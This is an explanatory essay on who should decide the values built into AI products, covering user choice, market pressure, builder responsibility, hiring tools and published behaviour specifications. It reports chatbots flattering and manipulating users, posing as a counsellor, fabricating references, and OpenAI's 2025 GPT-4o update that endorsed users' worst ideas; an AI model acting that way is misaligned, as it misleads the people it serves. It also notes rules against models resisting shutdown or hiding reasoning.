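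In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the option for adult content had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI did begin using age detection for another purpose, enrolling every user it identified as under 18 in a stricter version without romantic language.

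Someone who values autonomy could accept the delay until OpenAI could reliably tell adults from children. Worry about adults' emotional attachment may well be justified, but it is a reason to protect adults from their own choices, which Altman had said OpenAI would avoid. Altman had announced the feature in the name of adults, but OpenAI, rather than those adults, decided to offer it and then to withhold it.

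OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a published document in which a developer states how its models should act. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, after the October 2026 revision, OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, businesses building on its models direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within whatever room is left. One of the revised document's five values is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

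### "Regulate uses, not models"

A related view in debates about legislation goes by the slogan "regulate uses, not models". The law would restrict particular uses of AI, such as fraud or discriminatory hiring, and put few duties on developers for building a general-purpose model. Legislators would still set the limits, but whoever used the model would have to obey them.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has pressed this view on the US Congress. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI, argued for it in 2024 while opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would have to close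 down or make motors too small to be useful.

Probably the best argument comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay of the same year by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into clicking on a link, can be worded exactly like an honest one. The harm lies in where the link leads, and the model that drafts the text may not have that information. A developer therefore cannot train a model to refuse to write any phishing emails unless it also refuses to write many ordinary ones. An email provider or a browser, however, can check the link. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model.

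Opponents of developer duties also worry that a duty to prevent every misuse could end the open release of models, leaving the technology to a few large companies. A developer cannot supervise what people do with a model after they download it.

This argument is strong when misuse looks innocent to the developer, but weaker when nobody misuses anything. The child who talked to Kumma, the AI teddy bear, did nothing wrong. A law on toys could have bound FoloToy, but FoloToy could not retrain the model that generated the bear's words. OpenAI's difficulty with sexual training data also arose before any customer had typed a request.

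### Duties without the means

Sociologists use the term responsibilisation for turning a public or institutional problem into a moral duty of individuals or private bodies. Ronen Shamir's *The Age of Responsibilization* (2008) mainly analyses corporations, which were taking on social duties as governments relied less on command and more on encouraging others to govern themselves. Applied to consumers, the idea leads to the objection that people acquire duties without the means to carry them out.

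Maitra and colleagues make this objection to AI companies. ChatGPT carries a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. But the chatbot writes with the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, and someone who could easily check every answer would have less need of it. Character.ai, which offers companion chatbots, reminds users that they are not talking to a real person. Replika, a rival, warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues think such warnings may be reasonable, but ask why teenagers can freely use products that need them.

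Maitra and colleagues accept that some users have duties. Courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented, because lawyers have the training and the databases to look a case up. The objection therefore applies only where users lack the means to meet such a duty. It is also less convincing against Altman's erotica announcement, which they say deflected blame onto users, because Altman was offering adults a freedom. That freedom becomes a burden when a company blames the adult for the result, as companies sometimes do in court by arguing that the user misused the product.

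### What users read and change

Studies of online contracts give little reason to think that users know what they have agreed to. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98 per cent missed terms that let the company share their data with employers and required them to hand over their first-born child.

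Both studies predate ChatGPT, but chatbot users probably don't read terms any more carefully. Skipping them can also be sensible, because they are long and nobody can negotiate them.

Many users also leave settings alone. Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying subscribers could use a menu to choose a "reasoning" model, which was slower but better at hard problems. Altman wrote on X that month that 7 per cent of them had used one on a given day. The share rose to 24 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Many subscribers may not have needed the slower model, and the setting had little to do with ethics. Still, if so few people chose a better model from a menu, few are likely to look for a setting that reduces flattery.

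People do decide when a company asks them plainly. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and a large share of users refused. Users' power therefore depends partly on how the company presents the choice and which default it sets.

### Whom users blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked users who is responsible when a chatbot manipulates them. They interviewed 34 people about 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario paired a manipulative reply with a neutral one, and the interviewers did not tell participants in advance that one was manipulative.

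In one scenario, the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Of the 34 participants, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 said nobody was responsible. When a chatbot produced a list of academic references that were probably fabricated, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. More participants blamed users for falling for excessive flattery, but still only 6. One said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

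These users mostly did not accept the duty that responsibilisation would give them, although the sample was small and young, and opinions about blame do not establish who is responsible. One explained that a user "can't really avoid it if they don't even realize it's happening", referring to politically slanted answers. Only 17 of the 34 noticed the excessive flattery, whereas 31 noticed a chatbot's unrequested product recommendations. Another participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", so warnings may shift some blame even when they do not help anyone avoid the harm.

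The study also provides some support for user autonomy. In the 310 comparisons where participants recognised manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply 57 times, often because they found it comforting or fun. A company that removed all flattery would overrule some adults who recognise it and like it.

### People who are not users

The view is weakest when a system affects people who never use it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children. The users chose to do this, and the people in the pictures had no say in it.

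Under Mill's argument, the user has no right to do this, and OpenAI's ban on harming others follows the same principle. Someone other than the user must then decide what counts as harm to others and enforce that decision. Pluralism doesn't justify leaving the choice to the user either, because a personal setting would let each user decide what happens to a stranger's picture. The user's local knowledge may make the harm worse if he wants to humiliate a particular person.

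A law on how people use AI can punish someone who misuses it. Since 2025, for example, the US Take It Down Act has made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But prosecutors still have to find whoever posted the image, and by then others may have copied it. xAI can act earlier by making Grok refuse to generate the image.

Business customers raise a harder problem because their purposes are usually legitimate. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants knows what the job requires, has the right to decide whom to hire, and can change the settings or drop the system. But it wants to fill the post quickly and cheaply, while a good applicant whom the system wrongly ranks last is harmed by the mistake. She did not choose the system and cannot adjust it. A law on hiring could give her a right to an explanation or an appeal,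 but she may never learn that a system ranked her.

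## The view that the market should decide

A company can also leave an ethical question to the market. On this view, AI companies offer products with different values built in, people buy the ones they approve of, and a company whose conduct puts buyers off loses money until it changes. Users don't have to read the terms or adjust settings, as long as they can stop using the product.

### Friedman's argument

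The economist Milton Friedman is the usual authority for this view. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners. If he cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, he is spending shareholders' money if returns fall, customers' money if prices rise and workers' money if wages fall. Any of them could have given to the cause themselves. The executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. He probably doesn't know how to spend the money well, since running a company does not make him an expert on inflation or poverty.

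Much of this repeats the democratic argument. Friedman thought that people who want business to solve social problems because politics is too slow are trying to use "undemocratic procedures" to get what they failed to persuade a majority to support. He preferred markets to politics where markets work, because everyone in a voluntary exchange benefits or can stay out, whereas politics makes the outvoted conform. But he conceded that he saw no way to avoid politics altogether.

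People often quote only the headline of Friedman's essay, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. But Friedman also says that executives must obey the law and "ethical custom", and must compete "without deception or fraud". His view would not excuse a chatbot company that hid what it knew about its product's dangers.

With that condition restored, the argument settles much less. Boise State's online textbook chapter *Part 4* points out that once companies have to be ethical, much of the dispute between Friedman and his critics depends on what ethics requires. With AI there is often no custom to consult, because none has had time to develop on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell a lonely man that it loves him.

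Friedman also accepted that owners may pursue aims other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do. His argument therefore gives no reason to fault Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, if its investors knew it would turn some business away. If they didn't know, then on his view its chief executive was spending their money without their consent.

### Trust, variety and speed

The best modern case for this view starts from the claim that buyers notice how companies behave and reward the ones they trust. During the Pentagon dispute, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that "Consumers have already spoken". It also quoted Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, who applauded Anthropic for defending "what it felt were its ethics and were its business choices". On this view, customers can judge for themselves whether the company's ethics are correct, so Huddleston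 did not need to say whether they were.

Competition can also supply several answers at once, while an election produces one government for everybody. An adult can use a permissive chatbot and put a strict one on his daughter's tablet. Switching between them is easy, and many people already use more than one. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 fairly tech-savvy active users had used an average of 2.8 AI platforms each.

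The last advantage is speed. Within days of announcing its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI published details of the contract and Altman took questions in public. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* attributes this to pressure from users. Pearl's (2026) *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* reports that Altman also admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Few legislatures could have got an explanation so quickly. Also, unlike a bad law, which binds everyone until the legislature repeals it, a company's bad policy binds only its own customers, who can see what its rivals do differently.

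The variety is narrower in practice than in theory. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. People who dislike the values of all three can use another assistant, but few do.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Competition also gives companies an excuse to sell. Friedman warned that a company's customers and employees can desert it for others "less scrupulous in exercising their social responsibilities". An AI company can use this to argue that if a rival will supply the same thing anyway, refusing loses the sale and protects nobody.

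The excuse depends on how likely a rival is to step in and how harmful its product would be compared with the company's. Suppose the company's product would do harm *H*, the rival's would do harm *R*, and there is a probability *p* that the rival steps in if the company refuses. Refusing then leads to an expected harm of *p* × *R*, so selling does less harm only if *H* is smaller than that. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to step in, the company's product has to be more than 10 per cent less harmful than the rival's. If the two products are equally harmful, selling never does less harm than refusing, and it does the same harm only when the rival is certain to step in.

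So the excuse that a rival would take the contract anyway fails unless the company adds that it would do the job better, as Altman did with his claim about safeguards. But a company that wants the contract is a poor judge of how likely its rivals are to take it and how much worse they would do, since it has an interest in believing they are eager and reckless.

A rival may also need time to catch up. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic's AI was far better for warfare than any other on the market, and that competitors could take months to come close. If the insiders were right, the Pentagon lost some capability when Anthropic refused, even though OpenAI signed within hours.

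The probability also depends partly on what the companies do. Each treats its rivals' willingness to sell as fixed, although the rivals are reasoning the same way. The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have drawn the same lines as Anthropic, because "a collective no from the leading AI labs" would have left the Pentagon much less room. That would have been hard to arrange in a few days, and competitors who agree not to sell may violate antitrust law. It would also have been the private veto that Luckey objects to, and The Decoder grants that his objection raises a fair question.

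### Ethics as brand, liability or return

Business writers tend to ask how an ethical failure would hurt the company. Tomoko Yokoi and Michael Wade of the business school IMD, writing about a 2025 index of companies' AI maturity, call trust "a competitive asset" and recommend governance councils, bias audits and ethics training. Wade and Jochen Wirtz wrote on the same theme in the Harvard Business Review in 2026. IADS's *Responsible AI is becoming a growth strategy*, a summary for retailers of what appears to be that article, describes a framework that maps AI decisions against business performance and customer well-being. According to the summary, firms that govern AI well will "build loyalty, brand equity, and sustainable competitive advantage".

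News coverage does something similar. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) explained that companies were resisting the government "because the cost of that compliance is existential". When people deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement, Fortune (2026) took it as a sign that "brand trust matters to AI users". Critics of the agreement had been arguing about surveillance and weapons, but Fortune treated the dispute as a matter of OpenAI's brand.

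In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2025, Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, combines the two kinds of reason. She argues that businesses have a duty of care to prevent harm they can foresee. She also tells them to protect "their own bottom line", because consumers "see the brand" and do not distinguish between a company and its software vendors. She assigns the question to the deployer, whether or not it built the model.

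Such writing gives executives a financial reason for caution, and some evidence supports it. The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 915 executives and found that organisations investing more in AI ethics "consistently achieve higher operating profit". However, this may be partly because profitable companies can afford more ethics staff, and IBM has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI products.

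Protecting the brand is a reason to behave well only as long as good conduct is profitable. If a manipulative feature keeps customers and nobody finds out, the brand is safe and the company keeps the feature. Friedman said companies often used social responsibility as a "cloak" for spending that served their own interests, and he admired owners who refused to use it that way. In his view, a company that adds safeguards to protect its brand is simply pursuing profit.

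### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The reaction to OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War is the best test so far of whether users will punish an AI company for its conduct. On Saturday 28 February 2026, as news of the agreement spread, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775 per cent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, and it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower.

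Usage changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 per cent that Saturday, though usage is probably lower on weekends. By Sunday the number was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The protest was also fairly short. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT had led every day since. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about three times their average. By June they had fallen closer to normal, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*.

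Claude kept growing, though. Apptopia, a rival data firm, tracks each app's share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps. Claude's share rose from roughly 4 per cent in February to 10 per cent in March (Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), April edition). By April it was 13.1 per cent, while ChatGPT's share had fallen from 45.3 per cent in January to 38.1 per cent, Apptopia reported the following month.

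It is hard to say how much of this growth was about ethics. Apptopia noted in March that Claude had been climbing since late January and credited "product advancement and app install campaigns, not necessarily consumer support". Anthropic had also advertised Claude during the Super Bowl. But better software doesn't explain why so many people gave ChatGPT one star on the same weekend. Most likely, there was a real protest during a longer rise that had several causes.

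Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. Blacker (2026) found in *Gen AI Chatbots*, the June edition of Apptopia's series, that 65.8 per cent of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3 per cent in January. He concluded that Claude "is not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". Huang, using Sensor Tower's data, thought that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT switched to Claude. Both can be right if the people who switched were a small part of Claude's growth.

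OpenAI's consumer business survived comfortably. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users on mobile in May, according to Sensor Tower (2026). *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports that ChatGPT became the world's highest-earning app in the third quarter and that Claude ranked eighth.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge makes Anthropic's claim that its mission and its market align "more real than critical commentators had assumed". That seems too generous, because the Pentagon is also a buyer. Insiders cited by Axios expected Anthropic to lose tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years if it stayed on the government's blacklist. Claude's mobile revenue in July was an estimated $97.2 million, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). That figure leaves out web subscriptions and business sales, and a blacklist is a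 use of state power as well as a lost sale. Still, a company that looked only at revenue might well have decided to sign.

A company can learn little from even a large boycott about what it should do instead. Uninstall figures do not show whether someone who deleted ChatGPT that week objected to surveillance, to autonomous weapons or to the Trump administration, or was tired of advertisements. Meanwhile, 56 per cent of US consumers prefer brands to remain neutral on political issues, according to an Ipsos finding cited in eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

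### What buyers will pay for

A survey can separate motives that sales figures mix together. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user saw six pairs of imaginary subscriptions and, for each pair, could choose one or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. To express each feature's value in dollars, Zou divided its effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar difference in price.

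Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These sums are large for a monthly subscription and support the claim that a company's conduct affects what people buy. But the choices were hypothetical, and respondents still gave price as the main reason for 38 per cent of them, more than any other reason.

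More than 80 per cent of people said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant was trained on them, and only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the training policy was a stronger predictor of taking protective steps than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that the problem is a lack of information. If so, this also weakens the market view, since buyers cannot reward conduct they don't know about.

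Trust did not closely match use either. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT, but 58 per cent of all respondents relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7 per cent on Claude. Many respondents had never used Claude, so the comparison is rough.

All three features in Zou's experiment protect the person paying, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would pay extra to protect someone else.

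### People outside the sale

Suppose a tool for screening tenants saves a landlord $100 more than it costs him and earns its maker $50. It also wrongly rejects a good tenant, who loses $2,000 finding somewhere else to live. Together the three are $1,850 worse off, but the sale goes ahead because only the landlord and the maker have to agree to it, and both gain. Economists call the tenant's loss an externality. More competition doesn't help her, because a maker who spends more on avoiding such mistakes has to charge the landlord more for a benefit that goes to the tenant.

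Something similar happened with SafeRent, a real screening tool that put minority applicants at a disadvantage. Frye reports that the company paid a significant settlement and promised changes. The pressure came from litigation, since the applicants were not customers who could stop buying the tool.

Friedman defended markets by arguing that everyone who takes part either benefits or can stay out. The tenant neither benefited nor could stay out, so his principle does not cover cases like hers. By his reasoning, her complaint is a matter for politics, or for the law and ethical custom that he expected businesses to obey.

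When the market decides, strangers' interests count only as far as paying customers know and care about them. Some customers do care, and some of the people who deleted ChatGPT were probably thinking of foreign victims of autonomous weapons. But sometimes customers want the thing that does the harm. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, allowed sexual content because its founders wanted users to control what they saw, and it became a hub for pornography that included fake images of celebrities. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the site blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025 under pressure that included credit card processors and a new US law. Card processors are businesses, so some of the pressure came from the market, but Civitai's own users responded by using the site less.

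## The view that builders already decide and should answer for it

An AI product in use has to behave in some way while legislators debate it and customers compare prices. Some critics of deferral conclude that builders already make most of the value choices, whatever they say about whose job that is, and should answer for them. The argument has five steps.

1. A working system has to behave in some way in every case it meets. Refusing and doing nothing are also ways of behaving.
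2. Where people's interests conflict, each way of behaving favours some of them over others.
3. The builder sets the default.
4. The builder has therefore made a value choice, even if nobody at the company noticed.
5. Whoever makes a choice that affects other people owes them reasons for it, and should correct it if the reasons are bad.

A company is most likely to dispute the fourth step, because we usually say that people have chosen something only if they thought about it. But a company that sells software for sorting people knows it will sort some of them wrongly, so Dennis Thompson's reply to executives who plead ignorance applies here.

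The fifth step gives the builder a duty but no mandate, just as a driver who carelessly parks across someone's gate has a duty to move the car but had no right to block the gate.

OpenAI accepts much of this. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it wrote that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", a line quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained why it writes defaults. When someone wants to debate politics, for example, the model has to reconcile staying neutral with helping the person explore ideas. OpenAI thought working this out afresh each time would be impractical and make the model less predictable.

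### Winner and value-sensitive design

The idea is older than modern AI. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technical design can settle a dispute in a community without anyone voting on it. His best-known example is the overpasses on Robert Moses's Long Island parkways. Some left about nine feet of clearance, too little for a twelve-foot bus. Winner wrote, relying on a biography of Moses, that Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from his beaches. Bernward Joerges disputed the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), partly because the rules already banned buses from the parkways.

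Winner's example of the tomato harvester is a better comparison for AI, because it doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The researchers made harvesting cheaper, as they intended, but their design also favoured large growers over small growers and farmworkers.

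Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made a similar point about software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They wrote that bias can come from prejudices that existed before the program, from technical limits, or from people using the program in a setting its designers did not expect. To illustrate a technical limit, they imagine a database that matches organ donors with patients but cannot fit every patient on one screen. If doctors tend to pick from the first screen, the patients on it have a better chance of a transplant, even though the programmer was only deciding how to display a list.

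Friedman and her colleagues developed a method called value-sensitive design for catching such choices early. Designers first work out whom a system will affect and which values are at stake, then study how those people experience it and which technical features help or hinder each value. The method covers "indirect stakeholders", people affected by a system they never use, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software ranks last. It helps a company find its value choices, but a team that discovers a conflict between employers and applicants still has to decide how much weight to give each side.

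### Pitt's value-neutrality thesis

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, denies that objects can contain values. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he argues that only people have values, and that they act on them when they design, buy and use things. He points out that it would be hard to say whose values an artefact contained, because so many people contribute to it. He also argues that anyone who inspected Moses's overpasses would find stone and steel, but nothing they could identify as a value.

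Boaz Miller replies in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that people can identify an artefact's values empirically from its material properties, and that these values matter because objects often outlast their makers. A low bridge still blocks buses after its designer has died. People can compare it with a higher bridge and ask who gains from the difference, without assuming that the bridge has desires.

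But Pitt's thesis does little to excuse builders, even if he is right. He locates the values in people's decisions, and somebody decided how high the bridge should be. The builder would be excused only if users' decisions were the only ones that counted, and the thesis gives no reason to think so. Pitt's point about the number of contributors is a version of the problem of many hands. Having many contributors makes the values hard to trace to one person, but it doesn't show that there are none.

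Training also makes language models different from guns and bridges, which weakens the comparison. When someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, the advice depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Pitt's thesis is still a useful warning that people who complain about "a biased model" can forget to ask who trained it, tested it and decided to release it.

### A cut-off for job applicants

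An invented example shows how setting a number can involve a value choice. An employer hires through a recruitment agency, which buys a screening tool. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 are suitable. The tool scores everyone, and those above a cut-off get an interview. Each interview costs $100.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants passed | 300 | 150 |
| Suitable applicants passed | 180 | 120 |
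| Suitable applicants rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants passed | 120 | 30 |
| Cost of interviews | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Applicants sorted correctly | 860 | 890 |

Cut-off B saves $15,000 but rejects 60 more suitable people, a saving of $250 for each of them. Anyone who prefers B on these figures is therefore treating the loss from rejecting a suitable applicant as less than $250. More generally, if an interview costs *c* and rejecting a suitable applicant causes a loss of *v*, B is better only when 60*v* is less than 150*c*, or *v* is less than 2.5*c*. Better data could improve the estimates in the table, but could not settle whose losses should count towards *v*.

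An engineer would not avoid the question by choosing the more accurate setting, B, which sorts 89 per cent of applicants correctly against 86 per cent for A. This measure treats a wasted interview and a lost chance of a job as equally bad, and few applicants would agree.

The other parties settle only part of the matter. US law forbids discrimination, and under guidelines from 1978 federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are women, and B passes 90 men and 60 women. The pass rates are 18 and 12 per cent, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's and B fails the test. If B passes 75 of each, it meets the test but rejects 80 suitable people. In this example, the law limits how unevenly rejections fall between the groups, but not the total number of rejections.

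The employer decides what makes someone suitable and how many people to hire. If it has ten vacancies, either cut-off will give it plenty of good candidates, so it may not care which the agency uses. The agency chooses and buys the tool, and can probably move the cut-off. It also pays for the interviews, which gives it a reason to prefer B. The applicant decides only whether to apply. Nobody asks how much she values her chance, which might be far more than $250.

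If none of them sets a cut-off, the one the builder shipped applies. An engineer may have left it at 0.5 because common machine-learning software splits cases there by default. Nobody at the builder would then have weighed the number of interviews against the effect on applicants, but the builder still put the number into a product for sorting people.

The agency is unlikely to correct the mistake through experience, because it sees every unsuitable person who turns up for an interview but never finds out when someone it rejected would have done well. Complaints will therefore tend to push the cut-off upwards. The builder can do better by testing the tool on applicants whose suitability it already knows and showing buyers the results.

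The builder has one good way to avoid choosing the cut-off, which is to ship the tool without one and make the agency choose before the first applicant is scored. This would really transfer the decision, especially if the screen showed how many suitable people each cut-off rejects. A screen that showed only the money saved would steer most agencies towards B. So the builder would still be answerable for how it presented the choice, but not for the number the agency chose. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong as a claim about every setting, since a builder can sometimes require a choice instead of supplying a default.

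Chatbots leave much less room for this. A developer can ask a new user about tone or language, but it cannot ask in advance how she wants the model to discuss everything she may bring up, such as her divorce or her father's diagnosis.

### Values in deployed models

Researchers have measured some of these defaults. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer was likely to involve some judgement. They used a Claude model to label the values in Claude's replies and found 3,307 distinct values. The most common included helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed in 28 per cent of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

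The labels came from a model made by the same company, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Still, the study shows that many of a developer's choices appear as ordinary advice, where users are unlikely to notice them.

Different developers' models also resolve the same conflict differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a trade-off between two reasonable values, such as a firm's profits and fairness to its customers. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models diverged significantly. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok leaned more towards efficiency. The requests were artificial and deliberately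 difficult, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a difference. But if facts and good engineering settled these questions, the models should have agreed much more.

Hiring is again a clear example. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 leading models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time so that the CVs' contents could not explain the result. Across 70 professions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 per cent of the time. Most also favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt, much as Friedman and Nissenbaum feared that patients shown on the first screen would be favoured.

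When Rozado had the models score each CV separately, the advantage for women nearly disappeared. A deployer who asks for a comparison instead of separate scores can therefore change who gets an interview, perhaps without realising it. Both the developer and the deployer contribute to that result.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked some 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Their paper, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), reports that respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. Respondents saw less slant after the researchers told the models to be neutral. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, so perceived slant is not the same as error. The effect of the one-line instruction matters more here, because the developer could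 choose whether to include it from the start.

Some of these measurements are unreliable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to surveys about cultural values shifted with trivial changes in the layout of the questions. A model that agrees with a statement on a questionnaire may therefore have no stable tendency to act on it. Rozado's experiment with swapped CVs and Anthropic's study of real conversations are better evidence because they come closer to what deployed systems do.

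In 2025 OpenAI alone made the decisions that led ChatGPT to put more weight on pleasing its users. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse their worst ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

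A later study suggests why user ratings are a poor way to hand such a choice to users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated conversations with more potential for distortion higher than others. A developer that trained on user approval alone would risk encouraging what those users might later regret, and the decision to train that way would be the developer's, even though every rating came from a user.

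### Three behaviour specifications

Some developers now write down many of the defaults they want. Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. On 14 September, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October.

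All three companies put their own rules first, their business customers' instructions second and users' wishes third, but they differ in what they put at each level. Anthropic and Microsoft call these business customers "operators".

| | The company settles | Customers settle | Users settle | Role of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven absolute bans, strict honesty, basic protections for users | Purpose, persona, topics and many defaults | Matters such as bluntness and swearing | One consideration among several |
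| OpenAI | Fixed "root" rules, and "system" rules that can vary by product or age | How the product behaves within those rules | The work itself, and any defaults still open | A source of fixed rules |
| Microsoft | Human control, and limits that outrank finishing a task | Policies for their products, and appropriate use | Preferences within those policies | Existing duties stay as they are |

The absolute bans are mostly uncontroversial. Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties or to produce sexual material involving children, whatever the customer's reason. Microsoft concentrates on control. Hennis (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that its models must never resist shutdown or correction, and must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its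 AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that they also must not hide their reasoning. Microsoft is deciding a question about value as well as safety, because customers cannot choose to give up some oversight for a better result.

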